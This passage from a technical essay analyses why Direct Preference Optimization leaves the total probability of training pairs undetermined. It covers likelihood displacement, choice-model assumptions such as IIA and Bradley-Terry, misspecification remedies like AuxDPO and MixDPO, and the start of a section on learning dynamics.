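*C2-DPO* makes this case by treating DPO as a classifier that picks the better of two responses. The probability it assigns to the chosen response is

$$p_\theta = \frac{\rho_+^{\,\beta}}{\rho_+^{\,\beta}+\rho_-^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \rho_\pm = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^\pm\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^\pm\mid x)}$$

which is $\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$ in another notation. Plain DPO uses hard labels, meaning that the target for $p_\theta$ is 1. No finite margin reaches that target, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin widens. Some variants use soft labels, with a target of $1-\varepsilon$, to allow for mistakes by the labeller. Soft labels make the problem easier to see because they have exact solutions. Setting $p_\theta = 1-\varepsilon$ gives

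$$\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) = \eta\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x), \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The training loss gives one equation for two unknowns, the probabilities of the two responses. The rule that all probabilities sum to one does not settle their values, because it adds the probability of every other response as an unknown.

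If both responses in a pair have a reference probability of 0.10, with $\beta = 1$ and a soft label of 80%, then $\eta = 4$. Any policy that makes the chosen response four times as likely as the rejected one is then a perfect solution.

| Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.9995 |

These points lie on a straight line that runs down towards zero for both responses, and the loss is equally low everywhere on it. *C2-DPO* describes these as solutions with zero loss, which here means zero excess over the minimum, because the usual logarithmic loss cannot go below 0.500 with 80% labels. In the third row, the total probability of the other responses is still 0.80, as it was at the start. In the last row, they have almost all the probability, and the policy almost never produces the response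 that the labeller preferred.

A smaller $\beta$ changes the slope of the line but doesn't remove it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same 80% label requires a ratio of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, and both probabilities can still be arbitrarily small. A perfect ratio also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, since $\eta$ includes the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives the chosen response 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, then at $\beta = 1$ the perfect ratio is $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$. The trained policy would still produce the rejected response five times as often as the chosen one.

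*C2-DPO* shows that several relatives of DPO also leave the total probability of the compared responses undetermined. One is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one and in effect uses a soft label of about 62%. Changing the shape of the loss does not help as long as its only input is the difference between two log-ratios. Ranking more responses helps only a little, because a ranking of $k$ responses to one prompt gives $k-1$ ratios and leaves the responses' total probability undetermined.

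The loss constrains the division of the remaining probability even less. In the earlier example of a request with four possible answers, A and B are refusals that form the training pair, C is another refusal, and D complies. If A and B end at 0.16 and 0.04, C and D share the other 0.80. The loss is the same whether all of that goes to C or all of it goes to D, so it doesn't imply any diversion ratio.

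Economists face a similar difficulty when they estimate utilities, because adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change what people choose. They set one option's utility to zero, often that of buying nothing, and measure the others against it. This works because the data include people who bought nothing. A preference dataset usually has no such common reference, since the labeller never compares the two responses with others the model might have written.

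*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It finds that when preference data have certain peculiarities, relying on them alone leaves "few natural brakes" to stop DPO from reaching degenerate policies.

### A penalty on the training pairs alone

The argument so far shows that DPO allows both responses to become less likely. A second result links the DPO loss to a problem whose solution requires both to become less likely.

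The derivation of DPO starts from reward minus a KL penalty that covers every possible response. Now shorten the penalty so that it covers only $S_x$, the set of responses that appear in the data for prompt $x$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This looks like a poor objective, since a policy could now do anything with unseen responses at no cost. Yet it leads to exactly the same DPO loss. At an optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot bring a gain, so all responses that keep some probability must have the same marginal value. For a response in $S_x$, that value is

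$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right)$$

Setting the values for $y^+$ and $y^-$ equal gives $r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta m$, where $m$ is the margin. The full penalty gives the same relation, and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the same loss, so nobody could tell from the loss alone which of the two problems it came from.

The solutions differ greatly, though. An unseen response carries no penalty in the shortened problem, so its marginal value is simply its reward. Any probability outside the pair must then go to the unseen response with the highest reward, which we can call $\hat r$. Equating the marginal values once more gives, for each response in the data,

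$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{e}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta}$$

If the best unseen response has at least as high a reward as $y$, the last factor is at most 1, so $y$ ends with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This holds whether $y$ was chosen or rejected. *C2-DPO* proved the bound for DPO in 2025, and Pipano and colleagues extended it in 2026 to a broad family of penalties that can replace KL.

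The number comes from the shape of the penalty. A single term $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is negative whenever $\pi$ is below $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so making that response less likely than it was under the reference reduces the total penalty, with the largest reduction at $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}/e$. In the full KL divergence, larger positive terms for other responses always outweigh the negative ones, but the shortened sum leaves out those positive terms and keeps the negative ones. Pipano and colleagues show that for other penalties the bound is at the minimum of the penalty function, and they use this to design a loss with a minimum at the reference probability.

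Using the numbers from before, let the chosen response and all unseen responses have a reward of $\log 4$ and the rejected response a reward of 0, with $\beta = 1$. Under the full penalty, the chosen response ends with a probability of 0.108, the rejected one with 0.027 and the others with 0.865 in total. Under the shortened penalty, the figures are 0.037, 0.009 and 0.954. The chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one in both cases, so DPO's loss is the same, even though the chosen response's probability rises slightly under the full penalty and falls by almost two thirds under the shortened one.

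The main assumption is that some unseen response has a reward at least as high as that of the response being considered. Pipano and colleagues consider this mild, because $S_x$ typically holds two responses and everything else the model could write lies outside it. A good summary of a Reddit post nearly always has a slightly better version, and even an equally good paraphrase is enough. The rewards are also those a model assigns, which can be wrong. With so many texts outside the data, the model is likely to overrate one of them even when the chosen response is truly the best. The chosen response would gain probability under the shortened penalty only if its reward exceeded that of every unseen response by more than $\beta$.

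### What a penalty on all responses would fix

Another way to find the missing constraint is to split the loss into a part that uses the labels and a part that does not. Let $\delta$ be $\beta$ times the margin between two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and let $p$ be the fraction of labellers who prefer $y_1$. The expected DPO loss for this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\delta) = \log\big(2\cosh(\delta/2)\big) - \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\delta$$

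The second term contains the labels and favours widening the margin in the direction most labellers prefer. The first term is lowest at $\delta = 0$, where the policy gives the two responses the same odds as the reference model does, and rises as the odds move away in either direction. It is therefore a regulariser, a term that holds the policy near its starting point.

Since the regulariser needs no labels, one could apply it to any two responses, including pairs nobody has compared. If it covered all pairs of possible responses, each with some weight, it would tie the odds of every response to those of every other, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine their absolute level. A single policy would then have the lowest loss for a given set of labels.

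In practice, DPO computes both terms of its loss on the same labelled pairs. The regulariser then constrains the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but not the probability of either relative to the rest of the distribution. Some researchers call this likelihood underdetermination. On this account, the problem comes less from the theory behind DPO than from replacing a sum over all responses with a sum over a dataset.

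In the running example with the full regulariser, suppose the labels and weights again make the chosen response end up four times as likely as the rejected one, and the two count equally in the regulariser. The total is then lowest when the log-ratios of all unseen responses lie halfway between those of the pair. Relative to the unseen responses, the chosen response doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, so the three shares are in the proportion 0.20 to 0.05 to 0.80. Dividing by their sum gives 0.190, 0.048 and 0.762. This solution lies on the same line as before, but it is now the only one.

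The probabilities of all unseen responses shrink by the same factor here, about 5%, so the full regulariser again produces proportional substitution. This is a reasonable default, but it rests on a convention that effectively places every unseen response halfway in quality between the chosen and the rejected one, which no labeller has confirmed. A regulariser without labels for better responses also cannot lower the probability of both responses in a poor pair, as the ideal policy would.

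### The falling total of the pair

If the loss leaves the pair's total probability open, the next step is to measure what happens to that total. *Rethinking DPO* did so with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. The experiment used 1% of UltraFeedback, roughly 600 pairs, and went through them 100 times. Throughout training it tracked

$$\log\big(\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

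and under DPO this quantity fell steadily. The sum is a more direct measure than two separate curves, because a chosen response that merely loses probability to its rejected partner leaves it unchanged.

The result needs careful interpretation because two long texts have almost no probability to begin with. *Rethinking DPO* suggests that the decline probably extends to responses similar to the pair in wording or meaning, which would make the decline more important, but the sum doesn't measure this. The experiment also made a hundred passes over a few hundred pairs, far more repetition than usual, to make the trend visible.

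The evidence from larger models is similar. In *C2-DPO*'s experiments, the sum of a pair's two log-ratios fell sharply during DPO training. This is weaker evidence that probability leaves the pair, because the sum can fall even when the chosen response's log-ratio rises, if the rejected response's log-ratio falls by more.

Earlier work had attributed these shifts in probability to the fixed dataset. *Rethinking DPO* argues that the form of the loss is also a cause, because such a shift is a valid solution to it. The paper plots the loss for reference probabilities of 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. The loss is lowest along the whole edge of the plot where the rejected response's probability is near zero, whatever the probability of the chosen response.

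*Rethinking DPO* adds that the loss is steeper in the rejected response's probability than in the chosen one's. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as steep in the rejected one's probability, because a change of 0.01 is a larger fraction of 0.1. This imbalance depends on the choice of scale, since the loss is equally steep in the two log-probabilities, so it may not explain why training works mainly on the rejected response. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, not the probabilities directly, so the steepness on either scale does not determine whether the two probabilities will rise or fall.

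### From possible solutions to the one that training reaches

Underdetermination explains why both probabilities can keep falling without the loss ever rising, and why several losses built on the same difference share the problem, but it does not predict a fall. In the example with a ratio of 4 to 1, perfect solutions exist for every probability of the chosen response between 0 and 0.80, and only one eighth of that range is below its original probability of 0.10. On a logarithmic scale, however, the part below 0.10 is infinitely long and the part above it is finite. Counting solutions therefore cannot show whether displacement is likely, because the result depends on the scale.

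Two very small models show how much the final probabilities depend on the path training takes. Both start with a probability of 0.10 for each response in the pair and 0.80 for all other responses combined, and both train on the same soft labels until the loss reaches its minimum.

In one model, every response has its own adjustable score. The log-odds between the chosen and the rejected response are the difference of their scores, so a gradient step raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and changes no others. Training stops when both scores have moved by $\log 2$. The probabilities are then 0.190 for the chosen response, 0.048 for the rejected response and 0.762 for everything else, which is the same solution that the full regulariser selected. The chosen response cannot lose probability in this model, because its score is the only one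 that rises.

The other model has a single parameter $w$, which starts at zero. It adds $w$ to the chosen response's score and $2w$ to the rejected one's, so the margin widens only when $w$ falls. Training stops at $w = -\log 4$. The chosen response ends with probability 0.030, the rejected one with 0.008, and all other responses together with 0.962. The chosen response's probability nearly doubled in the first model and fell by 70% in this one. Since both models had the same loss, labels and starting probabilities, the difference comes entirely from how the parameters connect the two scores.

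Measurements on real models also show patterns that the loss alone cannot explain. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for four passes over the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With a smaller Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57%. Hard labels explain why the margin keeps widening, since with them a wider margin always lowers the loss, but they do not explain why the chosen response keeps losing probability or why it did so much more consistently in one setting than in the other.

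The $1/e$ result has a similar limit. It describes the optimum of the shortened problem, but the DPO loss is equally consistent with the optimum of the full problem. If training led to the shortened problem's optimum, the log probability of a chosen response would fall by at least 1 wherever an equally good unseen response exists, which is nearly everywhere. But in experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, the probability Mistral-7B gave to chosen responses rose. The shortened problem's optimum would also put all probability outside the pair on the highest-scoring unseen response, barring exact ties. The model would then give nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, which models trained with DPO do not ordinarily do.

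*C2-DPO* itself reports that DPO keeps the policy closer to the reference model than the shortened penalty would suggest. The experiment trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on UltraFeedback with several values of $\beta$, then sampled 32 responses per test prompt from each trained policy to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. Larger values of $\beta$ gave smaller divergences, although no term in the loss covered those sampled responses. *C2-DPO* suggests that little in training pushes probability to move among responses quite unlike those in the data. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how networks learn and does not follow from the loss.

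Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory of displacement covers optimal solutions and not the behaviour of the optimiser. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* raises a related doubt about the derivation of DPO as a whole. It argues that the interpretation of DPO as equivalent to reinforcement learning with an optimal reward may no longer hold under the constraints that are unavoidable in practical training. A real run takes a limited number of small steps from the reference model and may stop far from any optimum.

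*Rethinking DPO* also includes a toy experiment that shows where the probability goes. It trained a small network with random starting weights on four prompts. Each prompt had four possible responses, two in a training pair and two unseen. DPO lowered the probability of the rejected responses, but its effect on the unseen ones varied by prompt, and the unwanted behaviour was clearest for two of the prompts. The loss had the same form for all four prompts, so the differences must have come from the starting probabilities, the particular pairs and the weights that the prompts shared.

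## The view that the model of human choice is wrong

DPO assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If they don't, the rewards inferred from their comparisons are wrong, and even a perfect optimiser would move probability to the wrong responses. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that this assumption is false for text, because almost anything a person can write has many near-equivalents.

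### Synonyms on the list

In their simplest example, a language model guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. Adding "feline" to the list is like adding the red bus, because a logit model with equal rewards wrongly cuts the share of "dog" to one third. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is an even worse assumption for text, because a paragraph can have millions of paraphrases, far more than the handful of buses a commuter chooses from.

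Xu and colleagues replace the logit with what they call a dichotomy model, which has two types of people and two categories of response. Each person gets a reward of 1 from any response in their preferred category and 0 from any other, and picks at random among the responses on the list that are in that category. With equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers, "dog" stays at 50%, while "cat" and "feline" get 25% each.

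Suppose that 60% of people like informative answers and 40% like concise ones, and that each labeller chooses from two informative answers and one concise answer. The informative answers get 30% of the choices each and the concise one gets 40%. A logit model can match these shares only by giving the concise answer the highest reward, $\ln(4/3)$ (about 0.29) above the other two. A developer would conclude that concise answers are better, though most people prefer informative ones. If labellers saw only one answer of each kind, the shares would be 60% and 40%, and the model would correctly give the informative answer the higher reward.

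With $\beta = 0.1$, even a lead of 0.29 multiplies the ideal policy's odds of a concise answer by $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 18. If the reference model wrote informative answers 80% of the time, the ideal policy would write them only 18% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also prove when this reversal happens. Suppose that the reference model writes the responses on each list, and that a fraction $\zeta$ of its responses belongs to the category that the majority likes. Lists that happen to contain only one category say nothing about which is better. On the mixed lists, which have $n$ responses each, the majority's category takes up an average share of

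$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

A logit model with equal rewards predicts that labellers pick from the majority's category a fraction $F$ of the time. The true fraction is the majority's share of the population. If that share is smaller than $F$, the fitted reward for the majority's category falls below that of its rival.

In their simulations, $\zeta$ is 0.8 and the majority is 60% of the population. $F$ is 0.60 for lists of three and 0.66 for lists of four, so the majority's category loses when there are four responses. A better reference model makes this reversal more likely, because it fills the lists with responses that most people like, and these split the vote. The theorem applies to lists of three or more and covers both the older procedure with a separate reward model and a version of DPO extended to lists. As the dataset grows, the trained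 policy puts all its probability on the category that fewer people like. This total collapse is partly due to the set-up, in which the KL penalty has less effect as the dataset grows.

### One concise answer against three informative ones

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They sampled answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", and GPT-4 tended to add who Oppenheimer was. They also used GPT-4 to simulate the labellers, telling it to choose as someone who wants to learn more in 70% of cases and as someone who wants a concise answer in the other 30%.

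One training set had 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response. The other had 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. In both, the simulated labellers chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of 1,000 test pairs and almost always scored GPT-4's response higher. The reward model trained on lists of four picked the preferred response in fewer than half of the test pairs and tended to score GPT-3.5's response higher.

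Three GPT-4 responses that split 70% of the choices equally get about 23% each, less than the 30% that the single GPT-3.5 response gets. A logit model fitted to those shares predicts that 56% of people would choose the GPT-3.5 response when comparing it directly against one GPT-4 response, but about 30% do.

The experiment's conditions suited the theory, because the labellers were close to two pure types and the responses within each style were nearly interchangeable. Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results, but they report only this one. They also trained only a reward model, so the experiment shows a wrong ranking but not where a policy would have moved its probability.

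### What pairs protect against

Most preference data come in pairs, and a list of two has no third option whose presence could change the odds. This is consistent with the formula, which for $n = 2$ gives $F = 1/2$ whatever $\zeta$ is, and a majority is never smaller than one half. Xu and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the flaw "is not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then optimise against it. They object that the method breaks when someone changes the format. Longer lists occur in practice, for example when a customer service agent picks one of several drafts.

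They suggest that developers could turn a choice from a long list into several pairs, but warn that this may also have flaws. The most obvious conversion, which counts the chosen response as the winner against every other response on its list, would reproduce the error exactly. In the Oppenheimer experiment, a win for GPT-4 would produce one pair in which it beats GPT-3.5, while a win for GPT-3.5 would produce three pairs in which it beats GPT-4. That averages 0.7 wins for GPT-4 and 0.9 for GPT-3.5 per query, which gives the same false 56% for GPT-3.5.

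Two other methods fail even on ordinary pairs. Inclusive learning aims for a policy that mirrors the diversity of tastes in the population, and it uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward, without subtracting that of the reference model. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer one category of response to another. Inclusive learning then tries to make any single response from the popular category 1.5 times as likely as any single response from the other. If the popular category has 10 phrasings and the other has $N$, the popular one gets a total probability of

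$$\frac{10 \times 1.5}{10 \times 1.5 + N} = \frac{15}{15 + N}$$

This is 60% for $N = 10$, as intended, but 13% for $N = 100$. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has the same defect. It penalises the policy unless the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one by a set factor. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has far more equivalent phrasings than one that takes ten.

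DPO avoids this problem on pairs because its rewards are ratios to the reference model. If the reference model gives the popular category 80% and divides the other 20% among 100 phrasings, the small probability of each phrasing cancels in its ratio. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's target odds are $4 \times 1.5 = 6$ to 1, or 86% for the popular category, regardless of how many phrasings the other category has.

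The Bradley-Terry model can still be wrong when the data consists of pairs. It can match any split of opinion within one pair, but across several pairs it requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Populations with mixed tastes can violate this. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue therefore beats both red and green by three votes to two.

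A reward model fitted to these comparisons nevertheless ranks red first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that Bradley-Terry learning from pairs ranks options by their total number of wins, as a Borda count does. Red has seven wins, five of them against green, and blue has six. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. Without green, the model would rank blue first. A third option can therefore distort the ranking of two others even when labellers only compare two options at a time.

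The result also depends on how often labellers compare each pair, because a model that can't fit all the data fits best where it has the most data. If labellers compared red with blue ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted model would predict that 42% prefer red, which is nearly right.

### Estimating a choice model from a few options

IIA also makes it easier to fit models of choices with many options. A household looking for a home may face hundreds of thousands of dwellings, too many to include in the denominator of a logit model. In 1978 McFadden showed that a small subset is enough. The researcher keeps the dwelling the household chose, adds a few others by a known sampling rule, and fits the model as if the household had chosen from that short list, with one correction.

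Let $q(S\mid j)$ be the chance of drawing the subset $S$ when the household chose option $j$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that $j$ was the choice, given $S$, is

$$P(j\mid S) = \frac{q(S\mid j)\,P_j}{\sum_{k\in S} q(S\mid k)\,P_k} = \frac{e^{V_j + \ln q(S\mid j)}}{\sum_{k\in S} e^{V_k + \ln q(S\mid k)}}$$

The full model's large denominator is the same for every $P_k$, so it cancels, leaving a small logit model with $\ln q(S\mid j)$ added to each utility. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives in multinomial logit* (2021) ties this correction to the sampling rule. The correction often cancels too. In an example from *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026), the researcher starts with ten options and adds two of the nine unchosen ones at random to the chosen one. Each subset then has the same 1 in 36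 chance of being drawn whichever of its members was chosen, so the correction is the same for every option in it.

A training pair looks like such a subset, drawn from all the texts a model could write. When labellers see only the two responses, there is nothing to correct, because nobody chose from the full set. The correction matters when developers take a text that a person wrote freely and pair it with a sample from the reference model, treating the human text as the chosen response. For a pair of texts $a$ and $b$, the chance of drawing this pair if $a$ is the human text is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)$, and if $b$ is the human text it is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$. Putting these into the formula, with the policy's log-probabilities as utilities, gives

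$$P(a\mid \{a,b\}) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\right)$$

This is DPO's formula with $\beta = 1$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, training on such pairs would recover the distribution of human writing, because the samples would eventually include every text. A real dataset has only one or a few pairs for each prompt.

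The result also holds only if the logit model is true. Guevara and Ben-Akiva note that this assumption easily fails in large choice sets, since homes near each other share advantages that the researcher doesn't observe. Paraphrases share even more such advantages than nearby homes do.

Even if IIA held perfectly, McFadden's result would not supply information that the choices lack. It lets a researcher estimate how much people value each feature and predict demand for a new dwelling from its features, but only if those features vary within the subsets. If every subset contains only houses with gardens, the researcher can't estimate what a garden is worth. In the earlier example of a harmful request, A and B are refusals and D complies. Suppose a response's utility is $a$ times its politeness plus $b$ times its degree of compliance. Comparisons of A with B can be used to estimate $a$ but not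 $b$, because both responses refuse and $b$ drops out of the difference. More comparisons between refusals wouldn't help. IIA guarantees that the odds between A and B stay the same when D joins the list, but it doesn't determine how likely D should be.

### Correct judges and a limited policy

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, attribute the mismatch to the policy rather than to the model of human choice. They assume that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that labels are unlimited and that the optimiser finds the lowest loss. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so it can express only some patterns of reward. If the true rewards are not among these patterns, the estimate is misspecified, meaning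 that no setting of the parameters can match them.

DPO then finds a compromise. Gopalan and colleagues show that it minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p^\theta_{ij}\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true chance that a labeller prefers $i$, and $p^\theta_{ij}$ is the chance that the policy's log-ratios imply. The pairs that labellers compare most often have the most weight.

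Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta \propto (e^{\theta},\, e^{-\theta},\, 1)$$

Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has a probability of one third. Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. Response 2 is the best, so $\theta$ ought to fall. But comparisons between responses 1 and 3 favour response 1, and this policy can widen the margin between those two only by raising $\theta$. If those comparisons dominate the dataset, training raises $\theta$ and makes the best response less likely.

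| Training | $\theta$ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 50 comparisons of 1 with 3 and 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| AuxDPO, the same unequal comparisons | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

With unequal counts, the best response becomes the least likely, and the policy is worse than before training, even though no label was wrong. Gopalan and colleagues call this more extreme than ordinary likelihood displacement because the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it.

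The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. Without restrictions, these variables could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in reward that would not alter which way the policy should move. In the example, this forces responses 1 and 2 to share the same adjustment. An adjustment of 1.5 accounts for their joint lead over response 3, leaving exactly −0.5 for response 1 and +0.5 for response 2 for the policy to fit. With $\beta = 1$, this gives $\theta = -0.5$ regardless of the counts.

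On real models, a penalty on each batch enforces the constraint only approximately. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The untrained model answered 25% correctly, the DPO model 27% and the AuxDPO model 39%. Misspecification may not fully explain this large gain, because a separate adjustment for each response can also absorb mislabelled or unusual pairs that would otherwise distort the policy.

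### Richer models of the judge

If the Bradley-Terry model is too simple, one could borrow a better one from economics. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace DPO's logit with a mixed logit. They treat $\beta$ as a measure of how sharply a person distinguishes between two responses and let it vary from one comparison to the next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big]$$

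Training fits the distribution $p(\beta)$ together with the policy. One variant uses a log-normal distribution and averages over 16 random draws of $\beta$. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula.

Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets. They used GPT-4 Turbo to judge each trained model's answers to 425 test prompts against the answers from the same model before preference training. The percentages are win rates.

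| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic-HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic-HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

PRISM collects judgements from more than 1,500 people on topics that include contested values, and Community Alignment covers several cultures. The gains are largest on these two datasets, at least for Pythia, as expected if people there differ more. The fitted spread of $\beta$ also shrank quickly on Anthropic-HH, whose labellers were a narrower group, and stayed wider on the other two. But the gamma variant did 11 and 17 points worse than plain DPO on Anthropic-HH, where there was supposedly little variation to model.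 This may be because $\beta$ in DPO describes the judge and also sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to match a given preference, so learning it changes both.

As Imai and colleagues acknowledge, MixDPO models differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another but assumes that everyone prefers the same one. It therefore leaves out the kind of variation that matters in *RLHF and IIA*, such as that between dog lovers and cat lovers, who prefer opposite responses. Ordinary pairwise comparisons may not reveal such differences anyway. If 60% of judgements favour response A, 60% of people may always prefer A, or everyone may prefer it 60% of the time.

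For likelihood displacement, it matters more that the formula's predicted preference depends only on the margin and rises with it, whatever the distribution of $\beta$. The line of equally good solutions therefore remains.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalises the link between losses and choice models to all models in which the chance of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is $F(u(y) - u(y'))$, where $u$ is a utility and $F$ is an increasing function such as the sigmoid. By its main theorem, any increasing training loss can be paired with any such $F$. The training loss is treated as a composition in which $F$ turns the margin into a probability and a second function scores that probability. For any loss and any $F$, one can work out the scoring function that connects them, then choose the scoring function for the opposite label so that reporting the true probabilities gives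 the best expected score.

Developers therefore don't need to derive a new loss from a new theory of human choice, and the form of a loss doesn't commit them to a particular theory. Zhou and colleagues add a small experiment in which a loss outside the usual range won between 45% and 55% of comparisons with a standard one. The family of choice models is wide but still assumes a single scale of utility. The example of five people and three colours doesn't fit that assumption. Any such scale would put blue above red, yet all five people prefer red to green and only 60% prefer blue to green.

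The framework also allows labellers to abstain. It requires only that $F(z) + F(-z)$ be at most 1, and the remainder is the chance of choosing neither. If $F(0) = 0.4$, a fifth of labellers decline to choose between two equally good responses. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from the similar option of buying nothing in economics, which ties all utilities to a common reference. In their model, people abstain because two responses are hard to compare, not because both are too poor to accept. The chance of abstaining depends only on the difference in utility, so two excellent responses and two terrible ones produce the same data if the difference is the same. A label that meant "neither is acceptable" would add the missing information about the level of utility.

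### Unseen responses under perfect judges

We can test whether a better model of the judge would determine where probability goes by giving DPO a judge it describes perfectly. The only training pair is responses 1 and 3 from Gopalan and colleagues' example, and response 2 is unseen. The labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so with true rewards of 1 for response 1 and 0 for response 3, 73% of them prefer response 1. All three responses start with probability one third, $\beta$ is 1, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, with a margin of exactly 1. The table gives the result for three policies that differ in how their parameters connect the scores.

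| Scores of the chosen, rejected and unseen response | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta,\ 0,\ -\theta$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| A separate score for each | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| $\theta,\ 0,\ 3\theta$ | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.844 |

The unseen response's final probability ranges from 9% to 84%, and in the last row both responses in the pair lose probability. The model of human choice is correct in every case, and so is the reward difference it yields.

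The results in *RLHF and IIA* also rest on an assumption of this kind. The policies in its theorems have one parameter for each category, so the probabilities of all phrasings in a category rise and fall together, including phrasings that no labeller saw. This lets a mistaken reward for a few concise answers carry over to all concise answers. The assumption is about the network rather than the judges, and it may be a fair approximation for a network that treats paraphrases alike.

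A correct reward for every possible response would fully determine the ideal policy. A better model of human choice brings developers closer to such a reward only for responses whose relevant features vary in the data. For other responses, the reward depends on how the network extrapolates.

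## The view that gradient steps push probability to the likeliest response

Neither the loss nor the model of human choice determines which unseen responses gain probability, so Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a single gradient step on one response changes the probabilities of the others. They conclude that lowering the probability of an unlikely response moves probability to whichever response was already most likely.

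### The three factors in one update

Suppose training takes one step on prompt $x_u$ with target $y_u$, and we want to know how the prediction for another prompt $x_o$ changes. For one-token responses, Ren and Sutherland write the change in the log-probabilities as

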